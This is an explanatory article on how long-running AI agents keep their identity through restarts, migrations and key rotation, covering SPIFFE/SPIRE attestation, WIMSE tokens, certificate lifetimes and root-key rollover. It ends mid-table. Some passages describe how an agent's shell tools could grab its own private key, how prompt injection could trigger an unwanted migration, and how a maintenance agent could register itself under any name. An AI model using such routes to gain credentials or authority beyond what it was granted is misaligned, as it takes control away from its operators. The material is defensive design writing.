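# Credential rotation and identity continuity for long-running autonomous agents

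## What does a long-running agent need to carry through a restart or a move?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the model's output, using tools to read files, query databases, send messages and change settings on other machines. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools, keeps the agent's state, and holds or requests its keys. Many agents finish their work in minutes, but others run for weeks, and few parts of a running program last that long unchanged. Processes crash, keys expire, operators take machines out of service, and the company behind the model may retire the version the agent started with.

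Credential rotation means replacing the keys or other credentials a program uses to prove its identity, while that identity stays the same. Identity continuity is the broader question of whether a program still counts as the same program after a change. Other systems must check this before they accept the program's next request, and anyone who later reads the records needs to know it to work out which program did what. Operators of ordinary servers have dealt with both for decades, but agents add difficulties, partly because an agent can take part in its own restarts and moves.

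### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Programs often prove who they are with a pair of related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. To make a digital signature, the owner runs a message and the private key through an algorithm. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that message and that nobody has altered it since. Signing does not hide the message or stop an eavesdropper from recording it and sending it again. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the second limit in its definition of a digital signature. A service can guard against resent messages by sending the caller a new value to sign each time.

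A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, the hash. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, or work back from a given hash to an input that produces it. Two machines can therefore check whether they hold the same large file by comparing hashes of a few dozen characters.

A public key does not identify its owner, so an issuer checks the program and then signs a certificate, a short document that ties a name to the public key and usually carries an expiry time. A service that trusts the issuer can verify the certificate and then ask the caller to sign something with the matching private key, which a thief who has only the certificate cannot do.

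A token is data that a program presents to a service to gain access. Many tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, but some work only together with a private key. An API key, a string that an online service gives a customer for use in programs, is also a bearer credential and often has no expiry date.

### The example agent on day 1

Take a maintenance agent that an operator starts on cluster A, a group of servers under common management. It will run for 90 days, restart once a day, and move to cluster B on day 40. On day 1 it holds:

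- **An identifier**, the name by which other systems know it. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, require exactly one such primary identifier per agent, stable for as long as the identity lasts.
- **A private key and a certificate valid for one hour.** Ninety days of unbroken work take at least 2,160 certificates, and more if each renewal comes a little early, as it should.
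- **A user's delegated permission**, in the form of a token from OAuth, a standard through which a person can let a program act for them without giving it their password. The token contains both the agent's name and the user's.
- **An API key for an outside service**, say a monitoring company. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an antipattern for agents, because they are long-lived, hard to replace and carry no identity. The example agent has one anyway, since this company offers nothing else.
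- **A log** of what it has done, for whom, and with what permission.

### Who, proof, permission and history

This list involves four separate things: the agent's identifier (who it is), its credential (proof of who it is), its authority (what it may do), and attribution (which past acts are its own). *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source identity system for people and long-lived AI programs that keeps the first three separate by design. For attribution, it adds a rule that no change to an agent's present state may alter the record of who did what earlier.

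The separation matters when one of the four fails. Suppose cluster A loses power for two hours on day 12, and the agent's certificate expires during the outage. The agent's name is still in its configuration and on the access list of every service it uses, but the agent can't prove its identity until an issuer checks it again and signs a new certificate.

On day 20 the user withdraws the delegated permission. The agent still receives a new certificate every hour, and services can still verify which agent is calling, but they should refuse any request it makes on that user's behalf.

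The API key, by contrast, can keep working after the agent is retired. Suppose the operator retires the agent on day 90 and removes its name from every access list, but a forgotten copy of the API key remains in a backup. The monitoring company identifies the agent only by its key, so anyone who finds the backup can do everything there that the agent could.

Attribution can fail while the other three work. If several agents share one API key, the outside service records them as a single customer, and its records can't be used later to tell them apart. Shared keys are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. Wang and colleagues regard a related failure as the central danger for an identity system, in which the system accepts a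 valid proof but credits it to the wrong actor. This is harder to notice than a failed login, which prompts someone to look for the fault. Even their own software has this weakness, since parts of its audit trail still depend on an account number designed for human users.

The four can be stored separately in practice. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents an Amazon runtime in which an agent is a name with several separately held records. One holds the agent's permissions, and the agent can never write to it. Another is a log that only the harness writes to. When an operator retires an agent, the harness deletes the permissions, which ends the agent's authority, but keeps the log of its history. Wang and colleagues also protect agents' histories. They forbid giving a retired agent's identifier to a new agent because the two histories would merge under one name.

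### Restarting, moving, changing and copying

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for agent platforms, lists ten lifecycle operations and distinguishes an agent's identity from any one running instance, so that the agent can keep its authority and an unbroken audit trail through a restart or a move. Six of the operations matter most for credentials. The distinctions between the operations come largely from Zhao and Zhao (2026), who observe in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* that people often lump them together as "resume" or "fork".

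| Operation | What happens | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The process ends and a new one starts in the same place, with the same stored state | Credential: a key that existed only in memory is gone |
| Resumption | The agent reopens a saved session or task, sometimes from an earlier point | Authority: a used-up approval can reappear. Attribution: later acts drop out of the agent's memory |
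| Migration | The agent continues on another host | Credential: the old host's keys may not be usable. Authority: the new host may allow more, or less |
| Software change | The agent's code, prompts, tools or model change | Authority: whoever approved the agent approved the earlier version |
| Copying | The same saved state runs in two places at once | Identifier: two programs use one name. Attribution: their acts mix |
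| Forking | A new agent, with its own name, starts from another's saved state | Authority: permissions may come along. Attribution: so do memories of acts that were never its own |

Zhao and Zhao use "migration" more widely, for a change of model, harness or chat account as well as of host.

A plain restart is the mildest of the six, but it can still cause problems. L3M's harness writes each action to the log before starting it, so that a new process can determine what the old one left unfinished. But Eisenach and colleagues concede that the action and the record of its result are still separate steps. If the process dies between them, the log alone doesn't show whether the example agent's last command took effect, and a person or program has to check with the service.

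Resuming from an earlier point is worse, because restoring the agent does not undo what it has already done in the outside world. An ordinary program that repeats a payment after a crash can send the identical request, including the reference number, and the bank recognises the duplicate. A language model composes the request afresh, so it may not match the original. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran ten trials with a simulated bank, restoring the agent from a saved state each time, and got a duplicate payment in all ten; ten runs without a restore produced none. The trials covered only one model and one harness, but they also found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects across 12 widely used agent frameworks, which makes the result hard to dismiss as a quirk of the test. Single-use approvals have the same weakness. The restored agent holds the approval again with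 no memory of having used it, and a service that checks only the signature will accept it a second time. In the trials, a service that kept its own list of used approvals refused every reused approval. There is little research on this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent state, found only 27 with any rollback mechanism.

There are working examples of migration. Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, then Slack with Telegram. Hashes of its identity record and memory matched throughout, and its 22 past task numbers survived. The agent had no unfinished task at the time, so the case provides evidence about stored state but little about work in progress. To move an agent between small machines, *Wactorz* (2026) first stops it, then checks the larger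 pieces of its state by hash on arrival, and keeps the old copy until the new host confirms that the agent has started.

None of this requires moving the private key. In Zhao and Zhao's procedure, the migration bundle can refer to secrets without containing them, and the new host supplies them from its own store. For the example agent on day 40, the identifier and the log have to go to cluster B. The private key can be left behind and destroyed, because the agent can get a new key and certificate under the same name once an issuer has checked it on cluster B. The operator can release the API key to cluster B's credential store separately. The delegated permission is harder to carry over. The agent can probably get a fresh token from cluster B easily, but that doesn't establish whether the user who consented in January to an agent on one cluster also consented to its running on another, perhaps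 with different logging and weaker protection.

A software change raises the same doubt even when the agent hasn't moved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that installs a package and can then do anything the package can do. Its name and certificate remain valid, but the approval behind them was for the agent as it was before the installation. One proposed remedy puts hashes of the agent's instructions, tool list, model name and memory into the credential, so that any change voids it and forces a new approval. Because a working agent's memory changes constantly, this would need a way to tell significant changes from trivial ones, which a hash cannot do.

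Copying and forking differ mainly in what the operator intends. If the operator copies the example agent's directory to a second server, both servers have an agent with the same identifier, the same memories and, if the API key was in the directory, the same access. Zhao and Zhao conclude that a stable name is not enough to make either one the rightful continuation, and that an outside record must establish which is in charge. A fork takes a new name, so it does not claim to be the original, but it may inherit permissions it should not have. L3M gives a fork permissions no wider than its source's. *Agent libOS* (2026), another runtime for agents that modify themselves, rechecks each permission at the moment of forking and drops any that are expired, revoked or limited to a set number of uses. A fork made on day 30 therefore cannot regain the permission that the user withdrew on day 20.

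### How an agent differs from an ordinary service

Web servers also restart, move and change their keys, and much of the machinery for agents was first built for them. But an agent may decide to restart itself, which a web server does not normally do. OpenClaw, a framework for agents that run continuously, lets an operator block manual restarts of its central process, but applying a new configuration or an update is still allowed. The agent runs inside that process, so a restart also stops whatever it was going to do next, including checking that the restart worked. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Restart Resume*, a set of instructions for such agents, therefore requires the agent to schedule a callback outside its current turn before it restarts anything, rather than leave itself a note in the conversation, and to refuse the job if it cannot schedule one.

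Agents may rarely start such operations unprompted. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave OpenClaw agents timers that let them act on their own, but the agents rarely used them and instead asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work autonomously. Most supposedly autonomous actions still involved a person noticing a failure or restarting a job. These findings describe how those agents tended to behave in early 2026, and their permissions allowed them to do more.

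An agent also tends to collect credentials, whereas a typical service talks to a handful of known systems. The example agent starts with a certificate, a user's token and an outside key, and every further tool may add another credential. Each has its own expiry date and revocation process, and each may involve a different company. Renewing the certificate during a move does not renew the other credentials.

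An agent also reads web pages, emails and error messages as part of its work, and instructions hidden in them can change what the model does next, an attack known as prompt injection. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that the language model must have no access to credentials, so the harness holds them instead. This prevents the model from giving a key away, but the harness may still use the key for a request that a hostile web page prompted. L3M fixes the agent's permissions outside the model's reach, so injected text can change the model's requests but not what the agent is allowed to do. This helps only to the extent that the permissions are narrow, and a maintenance agent's rarely are, because its job is to restart services and move programs between machines. Otsuka and colleagues note that a workload certificate authenticates the container but does not guarantee what the process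 inside will do next. If a planted error message causes the example agent to move to cluster B on day 15, the issuer there may sign a credential for it because it is the right program on an approved host.

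## How can a program prove who it is without being handed a secret?

When the example agent's process first starts on cluster A, it has no private key and no certificate, and the issuer must decide whether to give it any. The agent could exchange a password in its configuration for everything else it needs, but that password is itself a secret that someone has to deliver, protect and replace from time to time. Anyone who copies the configuration file can also collect the same credentials.

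Workload identity systems identify a program by examining it from outside. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely deployed set of open standards, assumes that a new program holds no secret. The program requests its credential at an address on its own machine, and the service there identifies it using facts from the operating system or the software that launched it. The standard forbids any check that needs the program's active help. Encryption is optional on this connection because a program that has just started doesn't yet know whose keys to trust. Each address should therefore serve only one machine, so that unprotected traffic stays off the network.

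### From registration entry to certificate

SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, consists of a central server, which acts as the issuer, and a helper program on every node (one machine in a cluster). The helper's official name is the SPIRE Agent, but "node helper" is less confusing because the program contains no language model.

Before anything runs, an operator writes a registration entry on the server. SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* gives an entry three parts, which for the example agent might look like this:

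| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `spiffe://acme-ops/agents/maintenance` | The name to issue |
| Parent | `spiffe://acme-ops/cluster-a` | The node, or group of nodes, where the program may run |
| Selectors | Namespace `maintenance`, service account `maintenance-agent` | Facts that SPIRE must confirm about the program |

The two selectors come from Kubernetes, which many clusters use to place and start programs. Kubernetes sorts programs into namespaces and assigns them service accounts. On a plain Linux machine, the selectors might instead be a user ID or a file path.

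The identifier, or SPIFFE ID, has two parts. `acme-ops` is the trust domain, the set of systems that accept the same issuer's root keys, and the rest is a path the operator chooses. SPIFFE has no central registry of trust domain names, so two organisations can pick the same one by accident. Each would still reject the other's certificates, because their root keys differ, but the two could not connect their systems.

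When a node starts, its helper must prove to the server which machine it is running on, a step known as node attestation. In the example in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the helper sends the server an identity document that Amazon's cloud supplies to each virtual machine, and the server asks Amazon whether the document is genuine. The server can also ask for other facts, such as the machine's tags, to work out which groups of nodes the machine belongs to. Elsewhere the evidence may be a Kubernetes token or a key held in a security chip.

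If nothing on the platform can identify the machine, the operator can give the helper a join token, which is a secret shared in advance, so SPIRE doesn't always remove the need for an initial secret. But each token admits only one helper and expires on use, so a copy found later in a backup is useless. The helper also needs the server's public keys beforehand. These aren't secret, but an attacker who could replace them could pose as the server.

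The server then gives the helper a certificate of its own and the registration entries for every program allowed on that node. For each entry, the helper generates a key pair, sends the server a request to sign the public key, and stores the resulting certificate, all before the example agent has requested anything. This kind of credential, which ties a SPIFFE ID to an issuer's signature, is called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document).

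When the agent's harness starts, it connects to the helper and asks for its credential. Under SPIFFE, a request for an X.509 certificate, the most common kind of credential, has no parameters, so the harness can't ask for a particular name and receives whatever it is entitled to. The helper then does workload attestation. It gets the harness's process number from the operating system, uses it to look up the namespace and service account, and compares them with the registration entries. If they match, the helper delivers the certificate, its private key and the trust domain's public keys.

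The harness should then keep the connection open. The helper sends each new certificate and its new key over the same connection, so the harness never has to track an expiry date. Each message contains the full set of credentials. If one is missing from the latest message, the harness should stop using it, but SPIFFE relies on the harness to do so. A harness that ignores the change can keep presenting the old certificate until it expires.

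### Certificates, bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

SPIFFE defines three kinds of SVID, and only one is a bearer credential:

| | X.509-SVID | JWT-SVID | WIT-SVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Certificate | Signed token | Signed token containing the program's public key |
| Bearer credential? | No | Yes | No |
| What it authenticates | A connection | A request | A request |
| Typical lifetime | Minutes to hours | Seconds to a few minutes | Minutes to hours |
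| Support | Required, mature | Required, mature | Optional, still in development |

X.509 is also the format of website certificates. When two programs open an encrypted connection, each can present an X.509 certificate and prove that it holds the matching private key. This works well when the programs connect directly. But as Kasselman and colleagues point out, proxies and load balancers often end the encrypted connection and open another. The service at the far end may then have no direct proof that the example agent is calling.

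A JWT (JSON Web Token) travels inside the request, so it passes through proxies intact, but anyone who handles it on the way can copy it. SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* requires each token to name its audience, the service it is meant for, and strongly recommends naming only one. If the example agent sent the backup service a token that also named the database, the backup service could use that token to impersonate the agent to the database. Services don't have to remember which tokens they have seen, so a stolen token works until it expires. In *JWT SVIDs*, the access-management vendor Teleport sets the default lifetime to five minutes.

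The WIT-SVID also travels inside the request, but a service must reject it unless the sender proves possession of the private key. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* has several rules to stop services from accepting one as a bearer token by mistake. For instance, the token must not name an audience or travel in the part of a web request where bearer tokens normally go. This is the best of the three designs for an agent whose requests pass through proxies. The specification is still "incubating", though, and software support is likely to be limited at first. An operator starting now would probably use certificates inside the cluster and short-lived JWTs where a service accepts nothing else.

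### What the IETF working group adds

WIT stands for Workload Identity Token, a format from the IETF working group WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments). The group is developing internet standards for this kind of workload identity that don't depend on SPIFFE. The WIMSE identifier generalizes the SPIFFE ID, so every SPIFFE ID is also a valid WIMSE identifier. The IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines the identity token and a matching certificate, but leaves proof of key possession to other documents.

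One of these defines the Workload Proof Token. For each request, the harness creates a small token and signs it with the agent's private key. The token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. The receiving service checks the issuer's signature on the identity token, takes the agent's public key from it, and uses that key to check the proof. It then confirms that the hash matches and that the proof is addressed to it and hasn't expired.

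A thief with only the identity token can't create new proofs. A thief who intercepts the token and a proof could resend them, but a proof may last only seconds, and a service can reject any proof whose unique number it has already seen. If the proof covers only the recipient, an attacker who intercepts a request to restart one server could change it into a request to delete another. With HTTP Message Signatures, WIMSE's alternative method, the sender signs the request's method, its target and a hash of its content along with the identity token, and a service that checks all of these will detect the change.

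None of these documents was a finished standard by early September 2026. The table combines the IETF's *Welcome and Chair Updates* (2026), the minutes of the same July meeting, and IETF mailing list messages up to 8 September. A working group last call is the final round of comments before the group sends a document for approval.

| WIMSE document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Workload Identity Practices | How existing platforms issue credentials | Past the working group, under review by an IETF area director (July) |
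| Workload Credentials | Identity token and certificate | Working group last call (July) |
| HTTP Signatures | Signing whole requests | Working group last call (September) |
| Workload Proof Token | Proof of key possession | New revision under discussion (September) |
| Workload Identifier | Form of the name | Authors requested a last call (July) |
| Mutual TLS | Certificates on encrypted connections | Stable and close to a last call (July) |
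| Architecture | How the parts fit together | Authors requested a last call (July) |

By September, the group had also adopted the agent draft by Kasselman and colleagues under a new document name. The credentials draft's progress matters most because the proof token and the request signatures both build on its identity token. At the July meeting, its authors said the remaining comments concerned details.

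### Exchanging one credential for another provider's

An outside cloud provider won't accept a certificate from the operator's own issuer unless someone has arranged it. Suppose the example agent stores backups with a second provider. The operator first tells that provider which issuer to trust, which SPIFFE ID to expect and what the agent may do there. When the agent needs access, its harness gets a JWT addressed to the provider's token service and sends it there. The provider checks the signature, audience, expiry and SPIFFE ID, then returns its own short-lived access token. This exchange is called workload identity federation.

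This way, the agent doesn't have to store a long-lived key for the provider. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2025) describes how programs on cloud and container platforms can authenticate to outside services without managing such secrets. But providers handle the exchange differently. The WIMSE chairs summed up the common pattern as "I have a JWT, I want an access token" and listed three mechanisms, two based on OAuth and the third a set of proprietary ones. An agent that uses several providers may therefore need separate code for each. The chairs asked in July whether the group should take this on, and it hadn't yet done so.

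A related IETF draft, *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026), lets a program request a token from an OAuth server by presenting an SVID instead of the stored password that such servers often require.

The exchange has two weak points. It usually starts from a JWT, which is a bearer credential, and the access token it produces has its own expiry time. If the operator deletes the example agent's registration entry, an access token issued a minute earlier may still work. The exchange also doesn't help with the monitoring company, which accepts only its own API key.

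### The example agent restarts and moves

When the agent restarts on day 2, the new process connects to the node helper, matches the same selectors and receives a certificate with the same identifier. If the last certificate is still valid, the helper returns the stored copy, and the new process continues with the old key. Otherwise the process gets a new certificate and key. Each certificate has its own key, so the agent's key changes about once an hour while its identifier stays the same.

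Restarting a whole node can take longer. If the helper's own certificate has expired, as it might after the power cut on day 12, the helper must repeat node attestation before it can serve the agent. This is automatic with Amazon's identity document or a security chip, but if the node first joined with a join token, someone has to create a new one.

The move on day 40 is simple if both clusters belong to the trust domain `acme-ops`. Several registration entries can share a SPIFFE ID, so the operator adds a second entry with cluster B as the parent and the selectors that apply there. The agent starts on cluster B, passes attestation and receives a certificate with its old ID. However, until the operator deletes the first entry, a copy on cluster A can also get a certificate with that ID, because SPIFFE doesn't limit an ID to one program at a time.

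If cluster B has its own trust domain, say `acme-edge`, the agent's name has to change, because the trust domain is part of the name. The closest it can be is `spiffe://acme-edge/agents/maintenance`. Services on cluster A can't verify the new name at first, because they don't have the public keys of cluster B's issuer.

Trust-domain federation supplies those keys. Under SPIFFE, each trust domain publishes a file of its public keys, called a trust bundle, at a fixed web address. Another domain's operator configures the address, how to authenticate it, and the publishing domain's name, which the file doesn't contain. Software then fetches the file, every five minutes by default, to pick up new keys. In SPIFFE's *Deploying a Federated SPIRE Architecture*, the operator also creates registration entries that allow particular programs to federate with the publishing domain.

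Services must keep the two clusters' key bundles separate. If cluster A's services merged them into one list, cluster B's issuer could sign a certificate for any name in cluster A, and those services would accept it.

Federation lets cluster A's services verify the agent's new name, but it doesn't show that the old and new names belong to the same agent. The operator has to add the new name to every access list, and anyone reading the logs needs a separate record that links the two names. An operator who expects to move an agent can avoid this by putting both clusters in one trust domain, so the agent keeps its name. This weakens the separation between the clusters, because SPIFFE uses trust domains to mark security boundaries and isolate issuers. A thief with the shared signing key could impersonate programs on both clusters. Keeping the name is probably worth that risk when both clusters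 are under the same management, but separate companies will rarely want to share an issuer.

Federation also requires the two operators to know about each other in advance. There is no common way for a service to find the right keys for a trust domain it has never encountered. The IETF's *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (2026) proposes one, but it only connects a domain's name to its keys, and the service must still decide whether to trust that domain.

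### Limits of attestation

Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards and other documents for their usefulness to agents and considered only WIMSE and SPIFFE, which they assessed together, ready for production. But they class the SVID as an identity for a running process, separate from the identity of the model and from the agent's prompts and tools. The example agent's entry checks only a namespace and a service account, so the agent would still match if the operator replaced its prompts, its model or even the program itself.

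Stronger checks use measurements of the software, records of where it came from, or evidence from secure hardware. Kasselman and colleagues list all three but don't require any particular one. None of these would detect a prompt injection, because the attack doesn't change the software the operator installed.

The agent's tools create a more immediate problem, because the node helper gives a credential to any process that matches the selectors. If the harness runs the model's shell commands in its own container and under its own account, a command can connect to the helper and collect the agent's certificate and unencrypted private key, breaking the rule that the model must have no access to credentials. SPIFFE requires a fixed marker in every request to the helper, which makes it harder to trick a simple web-fetching tool into making one, but a shell command can include the marker. The operator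 should therefore run tools under a separate account or in a separate container that matches no registration entry and has no connection to the helper.

Identical copies of an agent can also share one identifier. If the operator runs three copies on one node, all three match the same entry and present the same name to other services. The issuer may even give them the same WIT-SVID and key. A serial number in the token can help an auditor find its issuance record, but can't show which copy used it.

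The July minutes describe a similar problem with sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. Karthik Rampalli told the group that sub-agents often act with the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from that agent. One participant asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. With SPIRE, a sub-agent running under the same account as the agent that started it could request the key from the helper. Giving each sub-agent its own account and registration entry would solve the problem for a few long-lived sub-agents, but would be awkward for hundreds that each run for a minute.

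An attacker who controls a node can take the identity of every program registered on it, because the helper obtains all their certificates and keys, whether or not the programs have asked for them. The attacker can also falsify what the operating system reports about which process is calling. Keeping keys in a security chip makes them harder to copy, but an attacker in control of the machine may still be able to use them there. The parent field limits the damage, because the server sends a helper only the entries for its own node. An operator who registers every program for every node, perhaps to make programs easier to move, loses most of that protection.

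A maintenance agent may have this kind of control as part of its job. With administrator rights on a node, the example agent could read other programs' keys without breaking into anything. On Kubernetes, operators commonly manage SPIRE by running commands inside the server's container. An agent with permission to run commands in any container could do the same to create a registration entry for itself under any name in the trust domain, and the issuer would sign a certificate for that name.

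## How are keys replaced or cancelled without stopping the work?

SPIRE renews the example agent's one-hour certificate, with a new key, about every 30 minutes, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The agent's other credentials, including the issuer's signing key, the root key above it, the user's token and the monitoring company's API key, change more slowly, and each has its own replacement procedure. In every case the old credential has to stop working, but not before the programs that depend on it can use the new one.

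### What rotation limits

NIST's Special Publication 800-57 is the usual reference on how long to keep a key. The current version is Revision 5, Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020). Barker and Barker (2025) drafted Revision 6 under the same title, but Encryption Consulting, a security firm, still directed readers to Revision 5 in September 2026.

The draft calls the time during which a key is authorised for use its cryptoperiod. Limiting it reduces the damage from one stolen key, the time attackers have to break into where the key is stored, and the amount of signed or encrypted material they can collect to work out the key. Barker and Barker give most weight to break-ins, because getting into a system usually takes less effort than defeating an approved algorithm. They suggest replacing a private authentication key, the kind the example agent has, after one or two years,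 and a private signing key after one to three. They describe these as rough guidelines and list reasons to use shorter periods, such as keeping the key in ordinary software instead of protected hardware. An agent that runs shell commands on the same machine as its key has more reason than most programs to use a shorter period.

An issuer can renew a certificate without changing the key, by signing a second certificate for the same public key. A thief who copied the private key can then use it with the new certificate, because the certificate isn't secret. The draft therefore counts all certificates for one key towards a single cryptoperiod. SPIRE avoids the problem by generating a new key for each certificate.

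Rotation does not stop misuse while a credential is valid. If a thief copies the example agent's key at 10:05 and the certificate expires at 11:00, services can't tell the thief from the agent for 55 minutes. Rotation also doesn't undo anything the thief did in that time, including creating other credentials. If the thief still has access to the machine at 11:00, they can copy the next key just as easily. Rotation has no effect on prompt injection, where the agent sends the harmful request with its own valid key.

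### Choosing a lifetime

Suppose a certificate is valid for a time L and the harness renews it after L/2. A thief who copies the key just after the certificate is issued can use it for nearly L. If the issuer fails just before a renewal is due, the agent can keep working for another L/2. The table compares two choices of L for the example agent.

| | One-hour certificate | 24-hour certificate |
|---|---|---|
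| Time between renewals | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| Longest a stolen key works | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Issuer outage the agent is sure to survive | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| Renewals in 90 days | 4,320 | 180 |

The risk from theft and the tolerance for outages both grow in proportion to the certificate lifetime L, so changing L improves one and worsens the other. Renewing earlier partly avoids this tradeoff. If the harness renews a one-hour certificate every 15 minutes, the agent survives a 45-minute outage and a stolen key still works for at most an hour, but this requires 8,640 renewals over 90 days.

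The two-hour power cut on day 12 outlasted the agent's one-hour certificate. A 24-hour certificate would have had at least ten hours left when the power returned, so the agent could have resumed without waiting for the issuer. But this works only if the key was stored on disk, where it is easier to steal and may end up in a backup.

More renewals also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If one renewal in 10,000 fails in a way that needs a person to fix it, the example agent has about a 35% chance of at least one such failure with one-hour certificates, and about 2% with 24-hour ones. Barker and Barker warn that short cryptoperiods can be counterproductive where an outage would be serious and key replacement is error-prone. But faults show up quickly in a process that runs every half hour, while a yearly process may fail after the person who set it up has left.

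A key lifetime of one hour is probably a good choice for an automated issuer with a backup server. An operator with a single issuer and nobody on call at weekends may do better with a day. Even an hour is long enough for an automated attacker to do a lot of damage, so the main benefit of short lifetimes is that keys found later, in a log or a stolen backup, no longer work.

### Replacing the issuer's signing key

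Replacing the issuer's signing key takes more care, because many services need its public half to check tokens. The issuer publishes a list of its current public keys, and each token identifies the key that signed it. Services keep a temporary copy of the list, or cache, to avoid fetching it for every request. If the issuer swapped one key for another in a single step, a service would reject valid tokens signed with the new key until it refreshed its copy, and would then reject valid tokens signed with the old key.

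The issuer can avoid both by publishing the two keys together for a time. Suppose services cache the list for up to one hour, tokens last 15 minutes, and clocks may be wrong by up to five minutes:

| Time | What the issuer does | Why it waits until then |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Publishes the new public key beside the old one and keeps signing with the old key | |
| 1:00 | Starts signing with the new key | Every cached list now includes the new key |
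| 1:15 | Nothing | The last token signed with the old key expires |
| 1:20 | Removes the old public key | A service whose clock is five minutes slow now also treats that token as expired |

sysdesign-wiki's *Zalando — JSON Web Keys (JWK)* (2025) describes how the online retailer Zalando uses the same rule for the last step. It removes a key at its retirement time plus the longest token lifetime plus a safety margin. HCL Software's *Key Rotation* divides the keys in its Domino server into pending, active and old, and publishes all three kinds for outside services. Its default cache time is a day, so a new key there should stay pending for at least a day.

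An issuer can easily leave out the wait before 1:00, because OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, lets it start using a new key at any time. The standard assumes that a service will fetch the list again when it sees an unfamiliar key. *Key rotation should require a delay*, a comment on that standard, points out that large systems may refuse to fetch a list they fetched in the last 60 seconds, because otherwise an attacker could make them fetch it constantly by sending tokens with invented key names. In *Caching JWKS signing key*, a discussion on the Auth0 forum, one participant says that a Microsoft library by default caches the list for 12 hours and waits at least five minutes between fetches. With that library, a service that fetched the list just before 0:00 could reject new tokens for up to 11 hours after the 1:00 switch, unless it fetches the list again when it sees the unfamiliar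 key. If the issuer skipped the wait and signed with the new key at 0:00, even a service that does fetch again could reject good tokens for up to five minutes.

In an emergency, there is no time to follow this schedule. Okta's *key rotation* documentation says the company can replace keys at short notice and that customers should look keys up dynamically. But if a thief has the old signing key, removing it from the list doesn't take effect everywhere at once. With a one-hour cache, a service that fetched the list a minute before the removal will accept forged tokens for another 59 minutes unless someone clears its cache. An issuer that expects to need emergency rotation should choose a short cache time in advance, even though this increases traffic.

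### Replacing a root key

A service can use a root key to check a new signing key, but there is no higher key to check the root key itself. Services get root keys through configuration files, software updates or firmware, and some rarely receive any of these.

The best-documented example is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into addresses. Resolvers, the servers that look names up, use this key to check that an answer is genuine. According to *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA published a new root key on 11 January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. It plans to mark the old key as revoked on 11 January 2027 and remove it on 22 March. The sequence matches the 80-minute one above but takes more than two years.

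DNS resolvers can detect a new root key automatically because the old key signs the list that contains it. According to ICANN, which oversees the DNS root, a resolver must keep finding the new key in that list for 30 days before trusting it. The delay gives the owner time to notice a key added by an attacker who has the old one. The long standby period also gives IANA a spare key that most resolvers already trust, in case it has to abandon the current key early.

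Before the switch, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted the new one. Resolvers that report are probably better maintained than those that don't, so the share among all resolvers may be lower. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, in the newsletter Domain Brief, found no major disruption in the first two days but some failures on older systems. An administrator reported undelivered email on servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or earlier, and a user found that a router's firmware contained only the old key.

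A private trust domain can replace its root keys much faster, because SPIRE's node helpers deliver new root keys to programs along with their certificates. The operator publishes the new root, waits until every service has it, starts issuing certificates under it, and removes the old root once every certificate issued under the old root has expired. A long-running agent can fail if it relies on its own saved copy of the root key. If the example agent's harness saved a copy on day 10 and the operator replaced the root on day 60, an agent restored on day 70 from the day-10 state would reject every service it called. The harness should fetch the current root keys from the node helper at every start.

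### Rotating refresh tokens

The user's delegated permission often comes as two OAuth tokens. The harness sends services the access token, which may last an hour. It sends the refresh token, which may last for months, only to the OAuth server, to get the next access token. Some OAuth servers also rotate the refresh token, so each use returns a new one and cancels the old one.

Replacing a refresh token each time it is used allows the server to detect some thefts. Suppose a thief copies a refresh token and uses it before the example agent does. The server cancels the token after that use, so it detects the reuse when the agent later presents the same token. It can't determine which caller is the thief, so the safe response is to cancel every token that came from the same consent and make the user approve the agent again. If the agent has retired and never presents the old token, the thief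 can keep refreshing undetected.

A legitimate agent can trigger the same response. The harness sends its refresh token, the server cancels it and replies with a new one, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The harness then retries with the old token, the only one it has, and the server can't distinguish this from theft. If access tokens last an hour, this could happen at any of 2,160 renewals in 90 days, and the user may be asleep when it does. Some servers accept the old token again for a short grace period, which lets the harness recover but also lets a thief use a stolen token during that time.

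The same failure occurs when two processes refresh at the same moment, or when the agent is restored from a saved state that contains an old refresh token. The operator can prevent both by letting only one process refresh and keeping the newest token outside the agent's saved state. A better design ties the refresh token to a private key. A copied token is then useless without the key, so the server doesn't need to rotate tokens to detect theft.

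### Cancelling a credential early

A service can find out in four main ways that a credential is no longer good:

| Method | What the service does | When a cancelled credential stops working | If the checker is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
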